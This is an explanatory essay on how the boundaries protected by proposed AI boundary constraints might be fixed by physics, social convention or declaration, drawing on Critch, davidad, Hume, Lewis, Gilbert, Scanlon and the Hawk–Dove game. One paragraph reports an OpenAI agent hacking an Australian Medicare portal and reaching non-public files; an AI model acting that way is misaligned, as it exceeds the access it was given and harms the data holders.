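# Grounding agent boundaries in social convention and self-declaration

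## Agent boundaries and why physics may not settle them

An agent boundary is the line between what belongs to an agent and what does not. The agent may be a person, an animal, a company, a state or an AI system, and its boundary can enclose a body, a mind, possessions and information. A boundary constraint is a rule that forbids an AI system or a person to cross another agent's boundary without permission. Law and everyday morality already contain many of these rules, such as those against assault, burglary and reading someone else's letters. Since about 2022, several AI safety researchers have proposed giving AI systems similar constraints, because they expect a rule against trespass to be easier to state exactly than a full account of what people value.

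Such a rule is only as definite as the boundary it protects. Some of these researchers have looked for that boundary in physics, in patterns of cause and effect that an AI system could in principle measure. Where that search gives no single answer, there are two other ways to draw the boundary. The first is shared convention, which puts it where people expect one another to place it. This idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and the American philosopher David Lewis worked it out in the twentieth century. The second is declaration, which puts the boundary where the agent says it is.

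### Critch's definition

The physical approach owes most to Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022), the first essay in a series on the online forum LessWrong. Critch starts with the examples of a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, the firewall around a local computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and a national border. In each case, a physical or cognitive layer separates a living system from its surroundings. Critch prefers "living system" to "agent" because a person who is doing nothing purposeful still has skin, and a country whose government is internally divided still has a border.

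Critch also says that a boundary has to mark a real division in the world, in a way that "isn't an entirely subjective judgement of the living system itself", and that it is not "just" an "arbitrary constraint or social norm". On that wording, neither convention nor declaration can make a boundary by itself, but "just" and "entirely" allow a norm or an agent's own judgement to contribute. In one of the essay's examples, an employee would like to hug his boss in a culture with a norm against touching people without their consent. The boss's personal space is then a kind of boundary, and asking permission is the protocol for crossing it. No membrane surrounds personal space, and its width varies with the culture. Critch considered calling the whole series "membranes" but kept "boundaries" for its connotation of social norms, and the essay relies on convention where no strong physical barrier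 exists.

### What the boundary is for

The most ambitious use of the idea came from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), davidad sketched a system in which people and AI tools build an explicit model of the world, AI searches for plans, and a formal checker approves a plan only if it can prove bounds on how the plan performs in that model. Such a checker needs a safety property in mathematical form. davidad hypothesised that there is a set of features, understandable to people, such that humanity very probably survives if all of them stay near zero. davidad was optimistic about finding these features largely because of work by Critch and by Scott Garrabrant, another researcher on the foundations of agency. In a published exchange about the plan, davidad said the ultimate goal was to formalise injunctions against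 doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, against excluding humans from cooperation.

Protecting boundaries is appealing as a goal for AI safety because it is modest. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reproduces a comment in which davidad states the goal as to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" and calls it nowhere near as ambitious as "human values". What such a goal covers depends heavily on where the boundaries are drawn. According to an explanation of the plan that the compilation also reproduces, a system that guards boundaries could keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer takes place inside the boundary and treating it would mean crossing it. Even perfect respect for boundaries would not guarantee safety. A commenter on the compilation imagines an AI system that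 runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops, so that everyone starves even though the system has crossed no one's boundary.

davidad marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated in March 2024 and pointed readers to a successor programme at ARIA, a British public research funder. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme now concentrates on mathematical assurance tools and on cybersecurity, and ARIA (2026) reported in April that davidad had handed over its direction to Nora Ammann.

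Critch's first motive was different and came from bargaining theory. The standard mathematical solutions to a bargaining problem assume a fixed disagreement point, which is what each party ends up with if talks fail. In real negotiations this point is seldom fixed, because a party who dislikes how the talks are going can often damage what the other has to fall back on. The theory therefore applies only where something protects the fallback. For many people, that protection is a home they can return to. Critch concludes that boundaries have to be in place before bargaining can begin. If so, the first boundaries cannot come from ordinary bargaining.

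### What causal measurement leaves open

Later in 2022, Critch formalized the idea using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that once you know the blanket's state, observing one part gives you no further information about the other. If a person's skin and sense organs formed a perfect blanket, someone who knew the exact state of the skin and sense organs could learn nothing more about the person's insides by observing the weather.

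Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, divides the world into four: the environment E, the interior or "viscera" V, and a boundary with two components. The interior mainly controls the active component A, which amounts to the system's actions, and the environment mainly controls the passive component P, its perceptions. Leakage inward, or infiltration, is the information that the present environment carries about the next state of the interior and the actions, over and above what the system's own present state already reveals. With primes for the next moment in time, that is the conditional mutual information

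I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P),

which is zero when the environment affects the system only by way of its perceptions. Exfiltration is the mirror image, I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E). When both are zero the boundary is perfect. Critch does not expect to meet perfect boundaries, and so calls the real thing an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

Deciding whether a region is approximately bounded requires several choices. Leakage is a matter of degree, and the formula sets no threshold below which a leaky region counts as bounded. Someone also has to choose how to combine the leakage at each moment, and Critch allows an average, a discounted average or a maximum. A house that burglars enter once in twenty years has low average leakage but high maximum leakage. Before measuring leakage, someone has to decide which variables describe the world and how to sort them into four groups. Garrabrant, who called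 the essay a favourite, objected that some parts of a boundary will seem to respond to both sides or to neither.

More recent formal work also starts from a chosen boundary. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) models an agent and its environment as two systems that affect each other only through a set of interface variables, which form a Markov blanket. But the model defines these variables "at the chosen system boundary and scale", so the blanket depends on the choice of boundary and cannot justify it.

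Philosophers disagree about how much Markov blankets can show about agent boundaries. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. "Pearl blankets", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, are tools of statistical inference that belong to a model and can support only limited philosophical conclusions. "Friston blankets", named after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, are supposed to be real boundaries between a creature and its world, and deriving them requires strong additional theoretical assumptions. A 2022 commentary on the paper replies that nobody should have expected a general theory of agenthood to identify a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to doubt that boundaries are real. The dispute continues an older one over whether boundary talk reflects the structure of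 the world or only the organising activity of the mind, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries describes as deeply controversial.

The commentary's position creates a problem for a boundary constraint even if it is right. A nurse has a skin, belongs to a household with a front door, works in a hospital with a firewall and lives in a country with a border. All of these boundaries may be real, but an AI system instructed to respect boundaries still needs to know which of them to respect, and for whose sake, when the hospital wants data that the nurse would rather keep at home.

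A stronger objection to the physical approach, that Markov blankets cannot mark out agents at all, did not hold up. Abram Demski published the argument, which is due to Sam Eisenstat, in November 2023. It held that a blanket is a fixed set of variables while an agent moves in response to what it perceives, so no fixed set of places will contain the agent and only the agent. John Wentworth answered that the variables need not stand for places. They can be quantities such as the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin happens to be. Demski then conceded that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must fit neatly onto an underlying causal model. Part of the worry remains, because without that fit it is harder to say which variables are inputs and which are outputs, and Critch's definition needs both. Physics may well yield boundaries, but it yields many and does not determine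 which one to use.

How well a barrier holds is also a separate question from whether anyone may cross it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and reached non-public files as well as public ones. In purely causal terms, this was a leaky barrier. It counts as a trespass only if we add that the government had not opened those files to outsiders. Critch tries to account for this difference within the theory, using the example of two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA. Matter crosses both boundaries, but neither is violated, because each organism opened its membrane through its own decision-making. The same is true of a patient who consents to surgery. This is a good answer, but it relies on the agent's own choice, which is a step towards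 letting agents say where their boundaries lie.

### Two neighbours and a meadow

A simple case of what game theorists call a demand game helps compare convention with declaration. Two neighbours share an unfenced meadow of ten equal strips. Without consulting the other, each names how many strips are theirs, counting from their own side. If the two numbers add up to ten or less, as with six and four, each neighbour keeps what they named. If they add up to more than ten, the claims overlap, the neighbours fight, and both end up with nothing. This happens even if the claims overlap by only one strip, as with six and five.

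An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no one can gain by changing only their own. Six and four is an equilibrium because the neighbour with four strips would start a fight by naming five and waste a strip by naming three. The same is true of all eleven pairs of whole numbers that add up to ten, from ten and zero to zero and ten. There is also a twelfth equilibrium, in which both neighbours name ten. They get nothing, but neither can do better alone because the other's claim covers the whole meadow. Self-interest therefore rules out a wasteful pair like three and four, but it doesn't determine where the line should run. Critch notes that this problem also arises on a larger scale, since folk theorems show that the range of possible equilibria becomes very large when players meet repeatedly, or can talk and commit themselves.

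The neighbours need a reason to expect the same line, and private knowledge of a custom may not give them one. Suppose both have heard that meadows in the district are split in half, but the eastern neighbour is unsure whether the western one has heard it. Fearing a claim of seven, the eastern neighbour cautiously names three. If the western neighbour guesses this, the sensible choice is to name seven, and neither has followed the custom even though both knew it. Common knowledge would solve this problem, because each neighbour would know the custom, know that the other knows it, and so on.

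A focal point, also called a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling, is the option people pick when each tries to match the others without talking. Five strips each is an obvious candidate. If a stream crosses the meadow after the sixth strip, the stream may be a better one. It helps because each neighbour expects the other to have noticed it, even if it causally separates nothing because cattle and people can wade across. Critch speculates that respect for boundaries in general is a focal point, because very different creatures could all grasp ideas like information and causation. That might persuade the neighbours that there should be a line somewhere in the meadow, but they would still have to choose between the fifth strip and the sixth.

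Anyone who grounds agent boundaries in convention or declaration has to explain where the line is, why others should respect it, and what happens when lines conflict. A custom of equal halves divides a ten-strip field after the fifth strip, provided the custom is common knowledge, but a neighbour with nine children and no other land may ask what makes it fair. Under declaration, the western neighbour can set a line at once by announcing that seven strips are hers. The eastern neighbour can then ask why he should lose land because she said so, and can make an overlapping claim to seven strips himself.

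## How a convention can fix a boundary

Hume uses convention to explain how property can exist in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He argues that nobody can take another person's peace of mind, and that an attacker can injure another's body but gains no use of it, but that a thief can carry off possessions and enjoy them undiminished. Possessions are also scarce, and people are generous mainly to their family and friends. Hume concludes that unstable possession is the chief obstacle to living in society.

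Hume's remedy is to put possessions, as far as possible, "on the same footing" as mind and body. In terms of agent boundaries, the first, natural boundary is the skin, and convention extends it to include a coat, a hut and a field. Hume's starting point is slightly dated, because a stolen kidney is now of use to someone else and a thief can copy a diary while the owner still holds it. If anything, this means convention has more to protect than Hume supposed. Hume adds that the arrangement would be pointless if goods were unlimited or if people cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Nobody divides the air into shares, for example, and close friends hardly bother about who owns what.

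### Restraint without a promise

Hume argues that people came to leave one another's goods alone without first promising to, since promising is itself a convention and so cannot explain how conventions began. Each person sees that they benefit from leaving a neighbour's goods alone, provided the neighbour does the same, and each makes this known to the other. Hume compares them to two men rowing a boat, who pull together without having promised anything because each man's stroke is useful only if the other man rows too.

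People learn to leave each other's possessions alone more slowly than rowers learn a rhythm, because they learn it by suffering repeated breaches and only gradually grow confident that their neighbours have learned it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Hume was perhaps the first to make explicit that coordination depends on people knowing what to expect of one another. In the meadow, the western neighbour might keep her cattle off the eastern strips for a summer and find that the eastern neighbour's cattle stay off hers. After several such summers they have a boundary, though neither of them proposed it.

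Hume holds that property, rights and obligations make sense only once such a convention exists. He argues that there was no property to violate before then, but denies that violating property was therefore allowed. If he is right, a boundary constraint that covers possessions has nothing to protect until people have settled who holds what.

### Five rules for who gets what

A general resolve to leave possessions alone is useless until people can tell whose possessions are whose. For that, they need rules that depend on some plain fact linking a person to a thing, and Hume gives five in *Of the rules, which determine property*. He rejects the most obvious method, giving each thing to the person it suits best, because one thing may suit several people and everyone is a biased judge in their own case. This method would therefore restart the quarrels the convention exists to end.

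| Rule | Who gets the thing | How it might apply in the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| Present possession | Whoever holds it when the society forms | Each neighbour keeps the strips they are using now |
| Occupation | Whoever held it first | The first to graze an empty strip keeps it |
| Prescription | Whoever has held it for a long time, when nobody can trace the original title | A family keeps a strip it has grazed for as long as anyone remembers |
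| Accession | The owner of a more important thing to which it is closely joined | Soil that the stream slowly adds to a bank goes with that bank |
| Succession | The dead owner's children or near relatives | A daughter takes over her mother's strips |

Present possession decides ownership only at the founding, because applying it later would let every thief keep what he stole. The other four rules apply after that, and none of them depends on whether the owner is deserving. A judge who returns a fortune to a miser may do harm in that one case, but Hume thinks people gain so much from a stable rule that they should put up with such cases.

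Public benefit explains some of these five, but Hume suspects that they come mostly from the imagination. When people have to join a person to a thing, they look for a link that is already there. Suppose a German, a Frenchman and a Spaniard quarrel over three bottles of wine, one each of Rhenish, Burgundy and port. An umpire who wanted to look impartial would give each man the wine of his own country. The German might prefer the port, but everyone can see this solution and can see that the others see it too, which makes it a focal point.

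Hume also considers a rival explanation of occupation, that people come to own things by mixing their labour with them. One of his objections is that a herdsman can take possession of a meadow simply by grazing cattle on it. Hume's examples of accession are the fruit of a garden, the offspring of cattle and the work of slaves. He includes the last without comment, though it shows that a rule can be clear about who owns what and still be abhorrent.

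### The spear in the gate

Even a clear rule has unclear cases. Hume treats possession as a causal relation in which a person has the power to use, move or destroy a thing as they please. A boar in a snare therefore belongs to the trapper if it cannot escape. But "cannot escape" shades into "will probably not escape", and Hume finds no point where possession begins. Critch's leakage measure also lacks a threshold. The same degree of power can carry different weight in different cases. A hunter who has run a hare to exhaustion has a grievance if someone else grabs it, but a person reaching for a wild apple has none if someone quicker picks it first.

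In a footnote, Hume retells an old puzzle about which of two groups of Greek colonists owns a deserted city. Both groups hear that a nearby city has been abandoned, and each sends a messenger to find out. The messengers discover that the report is true and race to claim the city for their own side. The slower one, seeing that he will lose, throws his spear, which sticks in the gates before his rival arrives.

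Both colonies can accept that the first to take possession becomes the owner. Usually nobody has to ask whether that means the first to arrive or the first to make contact, because the same person does both. Here, one man's spear hit the gate before the other man reached it. Hume thinks the dispute cannot be decided, because it depends on the imagination, which has no exact standard to apply. Touching the gate and piercing it with a spear link a man to the city about equally obviously, but neither amounts to possessing it.

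The colonies could amend their rule so that thrown objects don't count, which would settle this dispute but not the next unforeseen one. In a later note on similar puzzles, Hume leaves the decision to municipal law, which can settle questions that human nature leaves open. Legal answers need not follow a single principle. For example, Roman law gave the writing to the owner of the paper, but the canvas to the owner of the picture. Such a law gives the parties an answer they can all find out. An AI system that took its boundaries from convention would need some comparable authority for its own borderline cases.

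### Lewis's definition

Hume describes conventions without saying exactly what counts as one. Lewis defines them in *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his definition as arguably the received view in philosophy. Lewis was mainly interested in language and wanted to show that people can have conventions they never agreed on. His theory starts from coordination problems, in which people's interests largely coincide but they could coordinate their actions in several ways. For example, two friends who want to meet have to pick the same place, but which place they pick matters much less.

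The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out the definition that most later writers discuss. Take some regularity R in how the members of a group behave in a situation that keeps recurring. R is a convention if the following five things are true, and it is common knowledge in the group that they are true:

1. All members of the group follow R.
2. Each of them expects the rest to follow it.
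3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. If all but at most one person conform to R, everyone wants the last person to conform as well.
5. There is a rival regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, and which everyone would want the last person to follow if all the others did.

Driving on the right satisfies all five clauses. The fourth describes what Lewis calls a coordination equilibrium, in which I could not do better by changing my own choice, as in any equilibrium, and also could not do better if any one other person changed theirs. No driver on the right gains when somebody else swerves to the left. Lewis contrasts this with a group of unpleasant people who like to dress as the majority does but also like to have a few badly dressed people to sneer at. They may all end up dressed alike, with none of them wanting to change clothes,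 but Lewis does not count that as a convention because each would be happy to see an enemy dress badly.

The fifth clause makes conventions arbitrary, but only in the limited sense that something else would have worked. There may still be reasons to prefer one option, and the police may punish people who choose another. Lewis argues that driving on the right is just as conventional when people are fined for driving on the left, since nobody would keep right to avoid a fine if all the oncoming traffic were on that side. Because all five clauses have to be common knowledge, Lewis's definition also requires people to know that an alternative exists. The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects that requirement. He imagines an isolated society whose religion teaches that its language is the only possible one, and argues that the language is still a convention. If Burge is right, people could also mistake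 a conventional boundary for a natural one.

### Choosing one split out of many

One of Lewis's examples resembles the two neighbours' meadow. Several people want to divide grazing land so that each can count on having one portion to themselves. Lewis concludes that any division they keep to is a convention, whatever its shape, because each person avoids trouble by using the land the others leave.

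Two of the eleven equilibria in which the neighbours' claims add up to ten are fragile, because a neighbour whose share is zero loses nothing by claiming a strip. In the other nine, which run from nine and one to one and nine, each neighbour would lose by changing their claim alone. The payoffs cannot narrow the choice further, because each neighbour has the same kind of reason to keep to any of these nine splits once they expect the other to.

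Something outside the payoffs has to make one split stand out. Schelling found that people who cannot communicate often match each other's choices in a new problem, far more often than by chance, by picking the option that is conspicuously unique, even if it isn't the best one. Lewis treats precedent as one source of this conspicuousness. Last year's line stands out because the neighbours used it before. They do not need to remember the same summers, as long as each has seen the line hold and expects that the other has too. The precedent can even be invented. Two friends who have heard a story about people who lost each other on the subway and met again at Charles Street may both go there when it happens to them, even if the story is false.

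Precedents can be ambiguous, however. Suppose you phoned me yesterday, the line went dead, and you called back. Today I phone you and the line goes dead again. I should wait if the precedent was that you call back, but dial if it was that the original caller does. The same problem arises in the meadow if the boundary has for years followed the stream, which runs after the sixth strip, and one winter the stream moves to the fourth. The precedent could be "six strips" or "as far as the stream". Hume reports that under Roman law, land that a river adds imperceptibly to a bank belongs to the owner of that bank, but a large piece that a flood tears away does not change hands until it has grown into the new bank and its trees have taken root there. Under a similar rule, the meadow's boundary would follow the stream if it shifted gradually, but not if a flood moved it suddenly.

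A precedent also has to make people confident enough that others will follow it, and Lewis points out that how much confidence is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose the custom is equal halves, and the eastern neighbour thinks the western one will claim either five strips or seven. If he claims three, he gets three in either case. If he claims five, he gets five when she follows the custom and nothing when she doesn't. He can expect to get more by following the custom only if he thinks the chance that she will follow it is above three in five. The more he could get for certain by claiming less, the more confident he would need to be to follow the custom.

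### When the neighbours want different things

Lewis's grazing example conveniently assumes that people care little which portion they get and that nobody ever thinks it worthwhile to take someone else's. Real neighbours may well care which portion they get. If the western neighbour prefers a seven–three split to an even one, and the eastern neighbour has the opposite preference, they don't rank the outcomes in roughly the same way, so the third clause of the definition fails.

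Although the six-four split fails the fourth clause, it is still a coordination equilibrium in the demand game, because neither neighbour gains if the other alone changes a claim. If one asks for less, the extra strip goes to waste; if one asks for more, they fight. They disagree about which equilibrium to be in. Other property rules also fail the fourth clause. The economist Robert Sugden discusses a rule under which whoever already holds a thing will fight for it and whoever arrives later gives way. A newcomer who follows this rule would be better off if the holder broke it and handed the thing over, so the rule is not a convention by Lewis's definition, even though it closely resembles one.

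Peter Vanderschraaf, a philosopher who reads Hume through game theory, resolves this by loosening the definition. Under his definition, an arrangement is a convention if each person has a decisive reason to keep to it when they expect everyone else to, some of them would have had a decisive reason to act differently had they expected something else, and all this is common knowledge. They don't all have to like the arrangement equally. Hume's text supports this reading, since each person leaves the others' goods alone on condition that they do the same, and Hume's founders keep what they already hold, however unequal the holdings are.

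Vanderschraaf and Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, also let people base their choices on an event that all of them can observe. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium. The Stanford entry on convention gives the example of two friends who want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If they randomise separately, using the equilibrium probabilities, they often miss each other and average only two thirds. If both follow the same coin toss, they always meet and average one and a half. A traffic light works in the same way, and so does one neighbour's having grazed a strip first. Each is a public event that gives the two parties different roles, and neither party can do better by ignoring it while the other follows it. Neighbours who wanted a fairer arrangement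 could alternate, so that she gets seven strips in odd years and he gets seven in even years.

The drawback of this broader definition is that it admits almost any stable division. Giving nine strips to one neighbour and one to the other satisfies it, since the poorer neighbour would rather have one strip than fight. Vanderschraaf's definition therefore explains how a line can hold between people with opposed interests, but not whether the line ought to be there.

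### Expectation and obligation

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that Lewis's definition misses something essential. A convention concerns what people should do, while Lewis's clauses mention only what they do, expect and prefer. The clauses cover everybody's expectation that the eastern neighbour will keep off the sixth strip, but not whether he is obliged to. Gilbert also points out that a convention can survive widespread neglect. For example, people may still owe their hosts a thank-you note after dinner in a circle where hardly anyone writes one.

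Lewis anticipated the first complaint. He argued that someone who breaks a convention acts against their own preferences and other people's, and that, other things being equal, one ought to do what satisfies both. Others will also see the breach and trust that person less. Gilbert replies that this shows only that conventions tend to acquire moral force, since perfectly rational agents could follow one of Lewis's conventions for years without thinking that anyone ought to follow it.

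Gilbert's objection has more force for property than for driving. Lewis's defence depends partly on the conformer's own preferences, and a driver wants to be on the same side as everyone else. The eastern neighbour, however, may badly want the sixth strip, particularly while its owner is away. In his grazing example, Lewis assumes there is no such temptation, but Hume admits that a single just act may leave the person who performs it worse off. According to Hume, people in a small group can see that breaches threaten the whole arrangement. In a large society their interest in preserving it becomes remote, and other motives have to support that interest. These include upbringing, concern for reputation and disapproval of injustice, which sympathy extends even to cases that do not affect us. These motives explain why people feel bound by property rules, but Gilbert could still ask whether they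 are bound.

The objection is less damaging to a boundary constraint than to a theory of obligation, because the constraint itself forbids crossing the line and relies on convention only to locate it. But its designers still need a reason to defer to convention, and expectations alone do not provide one.

### A boundary with nothing to see

All these examples have a physical marker, such as a strip of land or a city gate, but privacy often has none. In 1975 the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *The Right to Privacy* that privacy is a cluster of rights people already have over their bodies and property, rather than a distinct right. If a man keeps a picture in a wall safe and a neighbour uses an X-ray device to look at it through the wall, Thomson thinks the neighbour has violated one of the rights that come with owning a picture.

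Thomas Scanlon, another American philosopher, replied the same year in *Thomson on Privacy* that these rights do have a common basis in people's interest in having a zone where they need not be on the alert for watchers and listeners. Convention defines that zone. Ownership helps to mark its boundaries, but privacy norms determine how much ownership matters. For example, a hotel manager may not watch a guest through a hole in the wall, even though the guest owns neither the room nor anything in it except a suitcase.

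A causal measure of leakage would have difficulty finding the boundary around a conversation on a park bench, because light and sound pass freely between the two people talking and everyone who walks by. In many places, it is fine for a stranger to overhear a sentence in passing but wrong to stop behind the bench and record the conversation. The stranger who records it takes in more information, but no quantity of information marks the point where overhearing becomes eavesdropping. People who grow up with the custom know roughly where that point is, and people from elsewhere may place it differently.

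In Scanlon's account, the interest explains why there should be a protected zone, but more than one way of drawing the zone would serve that interest, and the convention settles which one is used. Hume's account has the same structure. There is a general reason to keep possessions stable, and a set of rules, partly products of the imagination, determines whose they are.

### Critch's turn to convention

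In early work on boundaries in 2022, Critch looked for a fallback first in a physical membrane. If there is none, the parties can use an existing convention. If there is no convention either, they can ask what convention they would agree to behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, where people choose rules without knowing which position they will occupy.

The unfenced meadow fails the first test. If the district has a custom of equal halves, the second step uses it to set the boundary. Otherwise the neighbours must imagine choosing a line without knowing which of them will live on which side. Behind this veil nobody has a position to protect, so the choice avoids the circularity of bargaining over a boundary that bargaining presupposes. The answer may depend on how much the veil hides, which someone has to decide. Two people who know only that there are ten strips and two households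 would probably choose five each, but they may choose differently if they also know that one household has nine children.

Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, asks whether some norms are focal points for intelligent beings in general. The essay begins with two people who must meet in Paris without having arranged a time or place. Most would guess the Eiffel Tower at noon, and they would be more confident if both knew that the phone network was down for everyone, since each would then know that the other was guessing too. Adding ten strangers to the game makes the obvious answer even safer. Critch then asks whether members of every plausible kind of civilisation, questioned separately, would call some behaviour good or bad if they were all trying to give the most common answer. The answer they would reach is the "cosmic Schelling answer".

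Critch's main example is stealing, which the essay defines as violating an agent's "resource boundaries" without permission, in a way that predictably unsettles expectations about who controls and possesses what. The verdict concerns only whether stealing counts against an action, and other considerations may outweigh it. The argument has five steps:

1. It is easy to make a case that stealing is bad. Anything with plans and internal structure needs some of its resources to stay where it expects them. This is as true of a cell's chemical pathways, or of programs sharing a computer's memory, as it is of a state.
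2. It is hard to make a case that stealing is good. In a civilisation that endorsed stealing, everyone would spend heavily on guarding everything. The exceptions involve beings with no separate plans at all, or a change in what the word means.
3. This asymmetry is easy to notice, because the case against stealing is short and general, and any case for it has to be contrived.
4. Beings who are trying to match one another's answers will expect the others to notice the asymmetry too, so the simpler answer becomes the focal one.
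5. "Stealing is bad" is therefore the cosmic Schelling answer.

If the argument works, the norm against stealing, unlike driving on the right, is not a convention by Lewis's definition. His fifth clause requires an alternative regularity that would have worked as well, and "stealing is good" would not have. People still converge on the norm through the same reasoning about one another's expectations. Some philosophers, including Cailin O'Connor, treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. On that view, the norm against stealing would be hardly arbitrary, and much less so than the choice between the fifth strip and the sixth.

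People can also converge on an answer without obeying it. Critch gives the example of communities where everyone would have known that "bad" was the expected answer to a survey question about premarital sex, yet most people were having it. Critch grants that the gap between is and ought remains, so Gilbert's question still applies. Critch answers that anyone with goals has a practical reason to respect such norms, because doing so makes an agent a more attractive partner. This is close to Hume's argument from interest, and it is weak in the same case, when an agent is strong enough not to need partners.

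### Is the question itself a human one?

In the discussion below the essay, a commenter doubted that other civilisations would ask about stealing in the first place. People who write software with AI agents routinely stop an agent that has gone wrong and take back its resources, and the agents do the same to their own sub-agents. A civilisation made up of countless agents serving one central intelligence might work like this throughout. It might regard such taking as good, because asking permission wastes time, or it might never think of it as a moral matter. On this view, stealing looks like a universal question only because people have conflicting values and cannot simply create a new, loyal agent to make use of whatever they seize. (Another commenter argued that groups may approve of stealing from outsiders, which is an objection about whom the norm protects.)

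Critch gave two replies. The first was that the example came out of work on a mathematical account of agents with boundaries. Critch had noticed that lasting agents "almost tautologically" come with tendencies to respect those boundaries, and had then looked for an English word for taking something out of another's boundary. The second was that the essay is about what real civilisations would answer if they were trying to answer this question, and doesn't assume that they are.

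These replies answer only part of the objection. The stipulation protects the claim about what beings would answer by making it hypothetical, and the commenter's civilisation could give the expected answer without having any use for the norm. The story about the word's origin shows that Critch did not start from a human moral rule, but also how much the argument draws on the earlier idea of a boundary.

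In a further exchange, Critch asked how often the user takes over a coding agent's work. If it happens after more than half of the agent's tokens (the small units of text that a language model produces), Critch thought it would be strange to call the program an agent in its own right, and more natural to draw the boundary around the larger system that includes the user. In that case, nothing has been stolen. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on deciding where the boundary lies before deciding whether there was a theft.

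### What the argument settles in the meadow

Suppose both neighbours accept every step of Critch's argument. She lets her cattle onto the sixth strip, and he calls it stealing. She agrees that stealing is bad, but says the strip is hers. The five steps don't settle who is right. Critch notes that the argument presupposes no particular property regime, and that even a radically communal society needs stable expectations about access. If the neighbours already have a settled expectation about the sixth strip, upsetting it counts as stealing under the argument's definition. If they have none, she has not stolen anything by that definition.

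The neighbours could apply the method to the line itself by asking where most beings would put it if all were trying to agree. If the question mentioned only ten strips and two claimants, a great many beings might settle on five each, by symmetry. But the neighbours also know that a stream runs after the sixth strip, that one family grazed the land first, and perhaps that the district has a custom. The more of these facts the question includes, the more it resembles the quarrel at the city gate, where each side had an obvious claim and neither claim was more obvious than the other. If the question leaves them out, the answer may contradict a line that both neighbours have relied on for years, and enforcing it would unsettle the kind of expectations that make stealing bad. A visitor from another civilisation who already believed that stealing is wrong would still have to watch where the cattle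 graze to learn whose strip is whose.

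## Why possession rules hold, and how far people and AI systems agree on them

A visitor can tell from the grazing cattle whose strip is whose only if the neighbours treat whoever holds a strip as its owner. It isn't obvious why they would, since a strip is worth having and its holder is sometimes asleep or away. Biologists faced the same puzzle with animals, which often give way to whoever reached a place first, without courts or promises. They explained it with a simple game theory model, which also shows when a rule of possession will break down.

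### A contest over one strip

In the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed to study animal contests, two players want the same thing. Suppose it is a single strip of the meadow, worth 4 to either neighbour. A Hawk fights until one player is hurt, and the injured player loses 10. A Dove makes a show of wanting the strip but retreats if the other player fights. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2 = −3. Two Doves share the strip and get 2 each.

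| Your choice | The other player fights | The other player gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | −3 | 4 |
| Give way | 0 | 2 |

Neither kind of behaviour can take over completely. In a district full of Doves, a Hawk gets 4 from every contest instead of 2. In a district full of Hawks, a Dove gets nothing, which still beats an average loss of 3. To find the balance between them, let p be the chance that the other player fights. Fighting then pays

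−3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p,

and giving way pays 2(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 0.4, which is the value of the strip divided by the cost of an injury, and each player then averages 1.2. Two players who always shared would average 2. The missing 0.8 comes from the 16% of contests in which both fight and one of them bears an injury costing 10.

Suppose one player is always visibly there first, and everyone follows the rule "fight if you hold the strip, give way if you are the newcomer". The holder gets 4 and the newcomer gets 0. Over many contests each player is the holder half the time, so each averages 2, and nobody gets hurt. An invading Hawk gets 4 as holder, because the newcomer gives way, but −3 as newcomer, because the holder fights back, for an average of 0.5. An invading Dove gets 2 as holder, because it has to share, and 0 as newcomer, for an average of 1. Both do worse than the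 players who follow the rule.

Biologists call such a rule evolutionarily stable. *Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) defines a strategy as stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse against it. An alternative that does equally well must do worse against itself than the common strategy does against that alternative. Fighting at random 40% of the time passes this test when the players can't be told apart, but fails once they can see who came first. A few people who follow the rule would get 1.2 against the random fighters, the same as everyone else. Against each other they would get 2, while a random fighter who met one of them would get 0.8. The rule can therefore spread from a few followers without anyone proposing it.

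The result depends on an injury being a greater loss than the strip is worth. A possession convention, which settles who keeps a thing by a visible fact such as who held it first, restrains only those who have enough to lose by fighting. Leimar and McNamara point out that when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from injury, always fighting becomes the stable strategy. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, since at most one of them can inherit the colony. In the meadow, where the strip is worth 4, a newcomer who would lose only 3 from an injury could expect (4 − 3)/2 = 0.5 from attacking the holder, and would have no reason to give way.

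### The reverse rule

The same arithmetic supports the opposite rule, under which the newcomer fights and the holder gives way. Each player is still the newcomer half the time, so followers of the rule still average 2. An invading Hawk wins 4 as newcomer and loses 3 as holder, again averaging 0.5, and an invading Dove again averages 1. By payoff alone, "holder keeps" and "newcomer takes" are as interchangeable as driving on the right and driving on the left.

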